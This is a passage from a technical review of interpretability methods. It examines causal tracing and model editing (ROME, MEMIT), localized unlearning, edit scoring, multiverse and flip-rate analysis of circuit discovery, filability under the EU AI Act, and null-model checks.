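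Restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect, so the peak at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together. A window this wide shifts peaks away from the ends of the network. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a ten-layer window at layer 1 covers only layers 1 to 5, while a window at layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 would therefore score higher than layer 1 even if every layer contributed equally. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that narrower windows moved many peaks from layer 5 toward layer 1, and from layer 24 toward layer 28.

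The last token of the subject is the most important position on average, but not for every fact. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric".

The best location varies between facts, which an average over facts can obscure. When Meng and colleagues picked the best MLP window separately for each fact, the probability of the right answer rose to an average of 23.6%, compared with 15.0% when they used the best single location for all facts. Some of that gap comes from picking the maximum of many noisy measurements, but Hase and colleagues also found that for many facts in GPT-J, the effect peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that researchers usually edit.

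The peak can move when the same fact is worded differently. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced GPT-2 XL's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt. They chose these individual examples to demonstrate a software tool, so the examples don't show how common such shifts are.

Larger studies have found that the layers differ between kinds of knowledge and between versions of a model. In GPT-J, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced formulas and verbal descriptions of rules to layers 2 to 4, and instances of the same rules to layers 13 to 15. *Moir* (2026) reports that instruction tuning moved the peak in a Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14.

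### How ROME and MEMIT edit a model

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP block as a memory that turns a key, representing the subject, into a value, representing what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME

1. computes the subject's key k\* by averaging the activations that enter W over a set of texts ending in "Space Needle",
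2. searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a" as little as possible, and
3. changes W so that k\* produces v\*:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

C summarizes the keys in ordinary text and helps protect other memories, but the protection is imperfect because similar subjects have similar keys. If C were the identity matrix and all keys had length 1, a similar subject whose key had a dot product of 0.6 with k\* would receive 60% of the change.

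ROME edits one layer, while MEMIT spreads the change over several. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, finds the hidden state that the last layer in the range should produce, then edits each layer in turn from the lowest up. In GPT-J the range is the six layers from 3 to 8, so layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the same edits one after another.

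Researchers must also decide how to choose the layer range. For MEMIT, the researchers restored whole hidden states with and without freezing later MLP outputs at their noisy values, and chose the layers where freezing made a large difference. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B by comparing the effects of freezing MLP and attention outputs, and also tested eight candidate ranges on the same 1,000 facts. *Moir* uses the adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect, but gives the width as seven layers in one place and six in another.

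### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL at many layers and token positions. Edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at layer 18 and the last token of the subject, close to the tracing peak. They took this as evidence that the facts were stored there.

Hase and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, measured each fact's tracing effect with a five-layer window, and used ROME to replace the fact with a false one at nine different layers. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

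$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}})-P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1-P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there, though they should be if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. Across all layers, the tracing effect explained 1.6% of the variance in rewrite scores, the choice of layer explained 94.7%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

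Most of the 94.7% of variance explained by the choice of layer must come from the difference between layer 28, the last one tested, and the others. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other tested layer, and the reported prediction errors imply that it was close to zero at layer 28. Scores on rephrased prompts had more room to vary, and the choice of layer explained 27.9% of their variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, so tracing still predicted very little.

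Hase and colleagues then tried to recover the link by making the editing task more like causal tracing. They ran each task with ROME, MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and fine-tuning of five layers. The table gives the range across these four methods.

| Editing task | Variance explained by layer | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer (the original task) | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
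| Insert the answer the model gave to the noisy subject | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Erase the right answer | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Strengthen the right answer | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Produce the right answer from a noisy subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

The last task has the same kind of input and the same goal as causal tracing, yet tracing added at most 3.2 points. It did no better on the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. The result also held for a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, and a ten-layer window, and when facts were located by setting activations to zero.

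These findings are compatible with Meng and colleagues' layer comparison. Tracing effects averaged across facts could help identify a good default layer even if the effect for a single fact doesn't help predict where to edit that fact. But agreement between two averaged curves is weak evidence, since both could peak in the middle of the network for unrelated reasons.

### Later comparisons of layers

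Newer studies mostly compare averages, and their results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects correlated with edit success at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much broader range of layers. Tracing agreed closely with two other localization methods in both models, so agreement between methods doesn't guarantee that they identify the best place to edit.

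In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects did produce better edits, but the paper compared only a few configurations. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) agrees with Hase and colleagues and uses gradients instead of tracing to choose layers.

In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the choice of layers to edit hardly affected the standard scores. In Gemma 3, edits to the traced layers succeeded 95.2% of the time, and edits to the last three layers succeeded 94.8% of the time. Edits to the traced layers scored higher on a finer-grained test of generalization (75.0 against 70.9) but lower on the matching test of whether other knowledge stayed the same (17.4 against 19.8).

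### Unlearning with a known location

In unlearning, researchers try to remove some of a model's knowledge, such as private data, without damaging the rest. Localized unlearning changes only the weights thought to hold that knowledge. Failure is hard to interpret in an ordinary model because the researchers may have chosen the wrong weights. Two groups avoided this problem by deciding in advance where the model would store new information.

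*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning on questions and answers about fictitious authors. It first compared three existing localization methods with random choice, changing 10% of the value vectors (the rows of an MLP's second weight matrix) each time. Random choice gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than all three methods in both models tested.

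They then trained a model on the facts it should keep, and taught it the facts it would later have to forget by updating only a random 10% of the value vectors. They tried to unlearn those facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, the average trade-off scores differed by at most 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no difference was significant (all p > 0.3). Five random seeds per condition are too few to rule out a small benefit, but knowing the exact location clearly didn't help much.

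In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about localization. They planted personal details of fictional people in randomly chosen weights of two OLMo models, then measured how well each unlearning method's changes singled out those weights. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. OracleGrad, which was given the location, scored 0.915.

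They also fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times to test whether the information could resurface. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO, an existing method that doesn't target the right weights, was equally resistant on phone numbers and driver's licenses. OracleGrad also has a different training objective from the other methods, so its advantage may not come entirely from the location. Running its objective on random weights would have separated the effect of the objective from the effect of the location.

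The two studies are compatible. Lee and colleagues measured what the models had forgotten right after unlearning, whereas Boglioni and colleagues also measured what came back later. Changes in the wrong place could suppress an answer without removing the information behind it.

Besides location, entanglement with other knowledge can make unlearning difficult. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and algorithms fixed and varied the model. Models that represented the knowledge to forget more separately from other knowledge had better trade-offs with all three algorithms. An edit in the right place may therefore still fail because it damages other knowledge that shares the same weights.

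### Wrong location or a different question?

One reading of these results is that causal tracing fails to locate facts. If a fact were stored in layer 18, editing layer 18 should work better than editing layer 6. Meng and colleagues used edit success to confirm their localization, so the failure of this prediction should reduce confidence in causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues instead suggest that researchers answer different questions when they trace a fact and when they edit it, because an edit in one layer can override information from another. Suppose layers 5 and 18 add 2 and 4 to the logit for "Seattle", and no layer adds anything to the logit for "Paris". An edit that makes layer 10 or layer 25 add 10 to the logit for "Paris" will change the answer, even though layers 5 and 18 still add to the logit for "Seattle". The edit's success is therefore not evidence of which layers stored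 the original fact.

Overriding explains why ROME works at almost every layer, but Hase and colleagues admit that overriding is surprising, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. They cite a study of BERT as evidence that researchers can't freely swap a transformer's layers, while Meng and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that changing the order of layers makes little difference.

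The results show that a successful edit at a layer doesn't establish that the fact is stored there. They don't refute causal tracing as a measure of which activations carry a fact, but that is a weaker claim than saying which weights store it. A restored MLP output depends on everything the earlier layers computed in the clean run, so a peak at layer 17 could partly reflect computation in those layers. If localization and editing are treated as separate questions, so that no editing result can count against a localization claim, supporters of the claim need to specify what evidence could count against it.

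One direct test would be to plant facts in a known layer and then run causal tracing without using that knowledge. If tracing missed the planted layer, it would be wrong about where the facts are stored. If it found the layer but edits to other layers worked equally well, where a fact is stored and where best to edit it would be separate questions. *LACUNA* doesn't settle this because it scattered the planted weights across most of the network and did not run causal tracing.

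Another test is to try to recover the old fact after an edit, either by fine-tuning the model on unrelated facts or by asking in a different format. The old answer should be easier to recover if the edit only overrode it than if an equally successful edit changed the weights that stored it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that the best place for a robust edit is where the model looks a fact up. If an edit changes only the later step that extracts the answer, the knowledge stays in the residual stream, where someone could extract it in another way.

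Benz and colleagues found a hint of overriding in a single example from GPT-2 XL. They converted the residual stream into token scores at each layer. Before the edit, "South" (for South Africa) became the top continuation of "Elon Musk was born in" at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the top continuation by layer 24, so the edited fact apparently took a different route to the output than the original fact.

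### Scoring an edit

These comparisons all depend on how researchers judge whether an edit worked. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct wrong answers to real questions. Average success was about 96% on the usual tests, but in Llama-2-7b-chat it was only 38.5% under more realistic conditions. To explain the gap, they varied the scoring rules on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

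| Scoring rule | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 41.2% |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 3.6% |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 0.3% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 0.0% |

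The usual test of knowledge editing feeds the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer (teacher forcing), cuts its output to the length of the correct answer, and gives credit for partial matches. GRACE, which stores new facts in an added module, did better than ROME on this test but failed completely on the most realistic one.

The last row may understate how often the models learned the fact, because some edited models gave the right answer and then kept repeating it, though such a model is still not very useful. Repeated editing caused much worse damage. After 1,000 edits in sequence, ROME's realistic success rate was 0.1% in all three models tested.

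Localization studies need checks beyond the edited prompt. Rephrased prompts test whether an edit works beyond the exact wording it was trained on, and prompts about neighboring facts test whether it changed too much. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on one false fact at a time, the edit succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.6% of rephrasings, but the share of neighboring facts for which the model preferred the right answer fell from 83.0% to 10.3%.

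Free generation can reveal damage that doesn't show in short answers. After one editing method changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL kept repeating the word "medicine". Some edits break the whole model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to change China's location to Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold.

The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best to edit. Hase and colleagues found that edits to later layers generally disturbed the model's other statements about the subject less, while edits to earlier layers did better on the other measures. When they averaged all the measures, the differences between layers shrank and the best layers moved slightly toward the middle.

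To support a claim about a layer range, researchers should run the same edits on randomly chosen ranges of the same width and on nearby ranges. The weight changes should be about the same size, and the method should be tuned separately for each range. Hase and colleagues tuned their methods for GPT-J only at layer 6, the default for ROME, which may have made edits at other layers look less effective than they can be.

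## Varying every choice at once

Most researchers who measure how an analysis choice affects a localization claim change one or two settings and keep the rest fixed. For example, someone who compares zero ablation with mean ablation usually uses one metric and one threshold. This approach can miss choices that matter only in combination, and it doesn't show what share of defensible analyses would support the claim.

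### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis as a remedy. A researcher lists the decisions in an analysis and the reasonable options for each, runs every consistent combination, and reports all the results.

Steegen et al. demonstrated it on a psychology study that found that fertility affects women's religiosity in opposite ways depending on whether they are single or in a relationship (p = 0.012). That result depended on five decisions, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" counts as single. Steegen et al. took most of their alternative options from the same psychologists' other papers. Only 7 of the 120 consistent combinations gave a significant result. In a second, larger study, 88 of 210 combinations did.

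They recommend "deflating" a multiverse like this with better measurement and theory. Rewording the ambiguous question about relationships, for instance, would have cut the 120 combinations to 40. Pre-registration doesn't deflate the multiverse, because it commits the researcher to one combination and leaves the results of the others unknown.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) added a graph and a test. The graph sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the options behind each one, so readers can see which choices raise or lower the estimate. The paper's main example was the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

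The specifications all use the same hurricanes, so their results aren't independent and a simple count can't show whether the effect is real. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which removes any true effect, and reran every specification. Repeating this many times shows what the curve looks like when names don't matter.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that including poor options in a multiverse can hide a real effect. If five decisions have two options each and only one option in each pair is justified, only 1 of the 32 possible analyses is justified. They cite a multiverse on teenagers' use of technology that included over 15,000 measures of well-being built from parts of questionnaires. For one questionnaire, they estimate that a single item has a reliability of about 0.14, compared with 0.80 for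 all 25 items.

They also object to mixing options that answer different questions. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, formally require all specifications to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Circuit studies have trouble meeting this requirement because zero ablation and mean ablation measure different effects.

### The flip rate

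A circuit study produces a set of edges and a verbal claim about them, so a curve of estimates doesn't summarize it well. Mahale uses the flip rate, which is the probability that two specifications picked at random yield different claims. If n_c of the N specifications yield claim c, the flip rate is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose that, of ten specifications, five locate a behavior in the early layers, three in the late layers and two in the middle layers. The sum is 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so F = 1 − 28/90 = 0.69.

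The flip rate, F, depends on how many claims are possible. When many specifications are spread evenly over k claims, F is close to 1 − 1/k, which is 0.50 for two claims and 0.89 for nine. Describing circuits in more detail allows more possible claims, so it tends to raise the flip rate.

### A multiverse of circuits

Mahale pre-registered this analysis for the 18,480 specifications he had counted for IOI in GPT-2 small. A short program turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator, one that gave the circuit's main layers (early, middle or late) and size class (sparse, moderate or distributed).

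One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time because of a software library error, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each yielded a claim.

The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of the specifications, followed by "late layers, sparse" at 28.5%. The circuits overlapped little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04.

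Mahale then calculated the flip rate among specifications that shared one choice.

| Choice held fixed | Options in the grid | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2% |
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 7 (6 ran) | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

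Agreeing on a metric would help most, but more than half of the pairs would still conflict. The metric explained less than 1% of the variance in log circuit size, however, while the interaction between ablation method and corrupted prompt explained 79%. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would probably standardize the ablation method, even though doing so barely lowers the flip rate.

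The surviving specifications are also an uneven sample of the grid. Nearly all of the 3,960 that used comprehensiveness (how much removing the circuit hurts performance) produced a circuit, but only 877 of those that used sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone) did. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the claims instead of the intended 25%.

### How circuit size affects the flip rate

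All of these figures are harder to interpret because the circuits varied widely in size. A third of the 7,561 circuits had only 10 edges, while 27% had 10,000, almost a third of the edges in the model.

These differences in size account for some of the low overlap. In 18% of all pairs, one circuit has 10 edges and the other has 10,000, so their Jaccard index can't exceed 0.001.

Circuit size also weakens the contrast between early and late layers. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges yielded the same claim, and the totals imply that it was "early layers, distributed". These 2,692 circuits make up 87% of those that yielded the most common claim. They probably don't locate anything, because even a random circuit of 1,000 edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks. The "early" label may reflect how the program handles very large circuits more than where GPT-2 small performs the task.

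Circuit size was distorting the results, so Mahale repeated the analysis on pairs of circuits with the same number of edges. When he also reduced the claim to the layers alone, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, above the 20% threshold for instability he had set in advance. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the discovered circuits carry some information about location. Without the control for size, the discovered circuits had looked less stable than random ones (73.2% of pairs disagreed, against 67.7%), because large random circuits all yield the same claim.

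The 27.1% figure is mostly an average of two extremes. By Mahale's counts, 53% of the same-size pairs consist of two 10-edge circuits, and 36% consist of two 10,000-edge circuits, which never disagree. At each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, the flip rate (with the size class included in the claim) was between 34% and 58%. Claims about circuits small enough to have a location therefore flip more often than the 27.1% average, but most of the evidence for this comes from 10-edge circuits.

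### Filability and the EU AI Act

Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding when a claim is stable enough to give to a regulator. Let π\* be the share of specifications that yield the most common claim. The claim is "filable" at tolerance α if

$$\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha$$

In the ten-specification example, π\* is 0.5. At a tolerance of 0.2, at least eight of the ten would have to agree for the claim to pass. For GPT-2 small, π\* is 0.411, so the claim fails at all three tolerances that Mahale chose in advance (0.05, 0.10 and 0.20). The simplest statement he tested, which had only two possible versions, had a π\* of 0.729 and also failed.

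He has in mind the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed many of the duties for such systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

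Mahale also cites Article 86, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Although those two dates do not cover Article 86 itself, they cover the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so the right may have little practical effect before the end of 2027.

The documentation duty, as worded, doesn't require a circuit. Filability matters for a provider that offers a circuit as evidence, but a provider might instead describe the system's general logic without any claim about its internal components, which would make filability irrelevant.

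A serious weakness of π\* as a pass mark is that it depends on who chooses the specifications. A provider could raise it by adding near-copies of an analysis that gives the preferred claim, and a critic could lower it by adding poor analyses. Mahale requires a citation for each option, which limits this but doesn't prevent it. Saraceno and Calcagnì don't treat specifications as a random sample or interpret their frequencies directly as probabilities. Steegen et al. set no threshold for a multiverse.

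High agreement can also come from a vague claim. "The behavior involves several attention heads" would probably pass at any tolerance.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Different circuits don't always mean that the model works in different ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt looked for separate circuits for common and rare words in a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the same five words again, and has to produce the target.

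They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed condition, and took three fresh samples for each of these five conditions. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

The circuits differed a lot, but word frequency explained little of the difference. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs from different bands. Most of the variation came from drawing a new sample and running the algorithm again.

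The circuits also worked on words from other bands. For each model, the researchers took the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the four models above 70 million parameters, these edges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges found in all five conditions recovered as little as 14% on their own.

In another test, which didn't depend on the circuits, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in a different band. In the same four models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This suggests that the models store the answer in the same form for common and rare words.

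The researchers report that edges found in only one condition help the other conditions almost as much as their own, but the edges they tested probably included some that several conditions share. In the largest model, adding the tested edges to the strict core raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others. The 75.6-point gain equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, yet a separate analysis found that edges unique to one condition add almost nothing. Shared edges would be expected to help the other conditions, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks.

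Circuits also didn't always transfer well. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Even if that is right, one circuit can't always replace another.

The alternative circuits are probably not independent of each other. When the researchers removed a circuit's edges and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others. A second, completely separate copying circuit should have kept working after the removal. The results fit a common core with interchangeable additions better than they fit several separate mechanisms.

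### A positive control

A test that could never detect different mechanisms would give the same results, so the researchers checked theirs on networks that do contain two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model copies a word from the prompt or ignores the prompt and answers from a memorized table.

Seven of the ten networks learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads impaired only copying and removing MLP blocks impaired only the memorized answers. This showed, before any circuit discovery, that the two rules used different components.

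| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average Jaccard index | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Circuit accuracy | 0.999 | 0.577 |

Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms. But the control is an easy case because the two rules relied on different types of component. Two mechanisms that share most of their heads would be harder to tell apart. The circuits also don't distinguish token positions or features within a component, so the researchers make no claim about specialization at those levels.

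### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The same study shows how much a circuit's score depends on what the researcher keeps when testing it. In edge-level evaluation, the researcher ablates every edge except the selected ones. In source-level evaluation, the researcher keeps all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected edge.

Suppose a head has 50 outgoing edges and the circuit includes one of them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only that edge, while source-level evaluation keeps all 50, so the circuit's score also reflects 49 edges that the algorithm excluded.

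The researchers scored the strict core both ways. Source-level accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. In the largest model, source-level scoring therefore made the core look almost complete, even though it did little by itself.

Source-level evaluation is a reasonable test of claims about which heads and blocks matter, but not of claims about particular edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that most circuit studies use some version of it. Such an evaluation would hide the problem studied in that paper, because an incomplete set of edges can score almost as well as a complete one.

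### Does a low kappa show different mechanisms?

Mahale considers the possibility that his circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism. He rejects it because they get different prompts right. His measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of prompts on which two circuits are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but their kappa was only 0.015.

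For the smallest circuits, the simpler explanation of this result is that they were close to guessing, since they were right 51% of the time on a task with two candidate names. Two sets of random guesses would also have a kappa of about 0, so that value isn't evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms. These circuits don't perform the task, so there is no point in comparing how they perform it.

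Kappa is also hard to interpret for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. Suppose two circuits implement the same mechanism, and ablating the rest of the model randomly flips 4% of each circuit's results between right and wrong. Kappa is 0.82 if the mechanism alone is right on 70% of prompts, but 0.18 if it is right on 99%. It falls even though the circuits are equally similar, because near-perfect accuracy leaves few shared errors to detect.

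The Darmstadt circuits illustrate this. The researchers chose thresholds to balance size against faithfulness, and in the models above 70 million parameters every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Average accuracy in these models was 88% to 96%, so two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts. The observed agreement is therefore little evidence that the circuits work the same way. Their kappa would probably be near zero too, although the transfer tests suggest a shared mechanism.

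Mahale's best evidence is from circuits of intermediate size, where accuracy was well above chance and well below perfect. Kappa was at most 0.047 at these and all other sizes. If one mechanism were at work, some prompts should be harder for all of these circuits, and kappa should be higher.

Even this depends on whether Mahale scored the circuits on the same prompts, and he doesn't mention a common test set. The random seed selected the prompts, and about four fifths of the pairs had different seeds. If he scored each circuit on its own sample, kappa would be near zero for those pairs regardless of how the circuits behaved.

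A better comparison would include only circuits that perform the task nearly as well as the full model, run them all on the same prompts, and compare their logit differences instead of right and wrong answers. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether Mahale's circuits reflect one mechanism or several. His finding about claims doesn't depend on the answer, because two circuits that work equally well can still lead one analyst to report early layers and another to report late ones.

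### Counting every explanation of a small network

A language model has too many possible circuits to list, so studies like these only sample them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

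The XOR of two inputs, A and B, can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only A is 1 or only B is 1.

| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
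| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods always give the same output, so they differ only in their intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues looked for those steps in two ways.

They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical operations that matched each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

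A single neuron can have several interpretations because the researcher decides which activations count as 0 and which as 1. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and a neuron outputs A + B, its value is 0, 1 or 2. The researcher can interpret the neuron as detecting "at least one" by putting the cutoff between 0 and 1, or "both" by putting it between 1 and 2.

The other approach was to start with a method and search the network for it. Méloux and colleagues tested two methods and counted a match only if changing an intermediate step in the method always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each method, so the interventions did not rule out either method.

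A circuit with a few harmless extra edges counts as a separate circuit, so the 85 circuits are not necessarily 85 rival explanations. This concern applies less to the 159 matches, because Méloux and colleagues excluded redundant versions.

None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the number grew quickly with network size. The median network had 38 interpretations when the hidden layers had two neurons each, and 910,000 when they had five. The larger figure is an undercount because the search skipped the densest circuits.

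Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Both this network and the smaller ones are toys, and a language model has to use its components for many tasks, which may allow fewer alternative explanations. In the small networks, training on more logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

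### What more data could settle

Larger samples of prompts can reduce disagreement about edges with slightly different effects. The Darmstadt researchers recommend at least five samples per condition for models with a billion or more parameters. Combining circuits by majority vote across their three samples raised accuracy by about 5 points. More prompts would help less when two routes through the model work equally well, because a tiny difference then determines which one ACDC keeps.

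More prompts wouldn't have resolved most of the conflicts in Mahale's grid. Using the same sample of prompts for both specifications lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 points. Bootstrap studies of single specifications found plenty of variation from sampling, but other choices cause most of the disagreement once they vary too. Researchers can remove that disagreement only by justifying one option over the others or by including the choice in the claim, for example "under mean ablation".

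We can't use data to choose between the two methods of computing XOR either, because there are only four possible inputs, apart from noise, and both methods are right on all of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. They also point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict or control a network, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

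A localization claim usually needs more than that, because it distinguishes one part of the network from the rest. When more than one circuit is valid, whether the claim holds depends on how specific it is. If every valid circuit contains the same core, a researcher who finds any of them can correctly say that the behavior depends on that core. The claim that the behavior depends on a particular edge is false if another valid circuit works without it.

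## Robustness checks compared across circuits, probes and edits

A localization claim can be wrong in several ways, and most checks can catch only one or two of them.

| Possible error | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|
| The result depends on which prompts the researcher happened to draw | Resample the prompts and repeat the analysis |
| The researcher picked the best of many options and tested it on the same data | Test the chosen option on held-out prompts |
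| The method finds something in any network | Run it on a null model, which lacks the mechanism |
| The result depends on an arbitrary choice | Repeat the analysis under other defensible specifications |
| The method misses real mechanisms or reports false ones | Run it on a network with a planted mechanism |

A probe's accuracy might be stable across bootstrap samples and hold up on new prompts, yet be just as high on an untrained network.

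### Networks with random weights

The dead-salmon argument is that getting an explanation from a real model is weak evidence that the model has a mechanism if the same analysis also produces an explanation for a system that lacks it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects such results from random networks for probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and other methods.

In the paper's own example, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. They averaged the activations over each sentence and reduced each layer to its principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

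Testing 20 components in each of 12 layers would give 240 correlations, and about 12 of them would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove these. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests.

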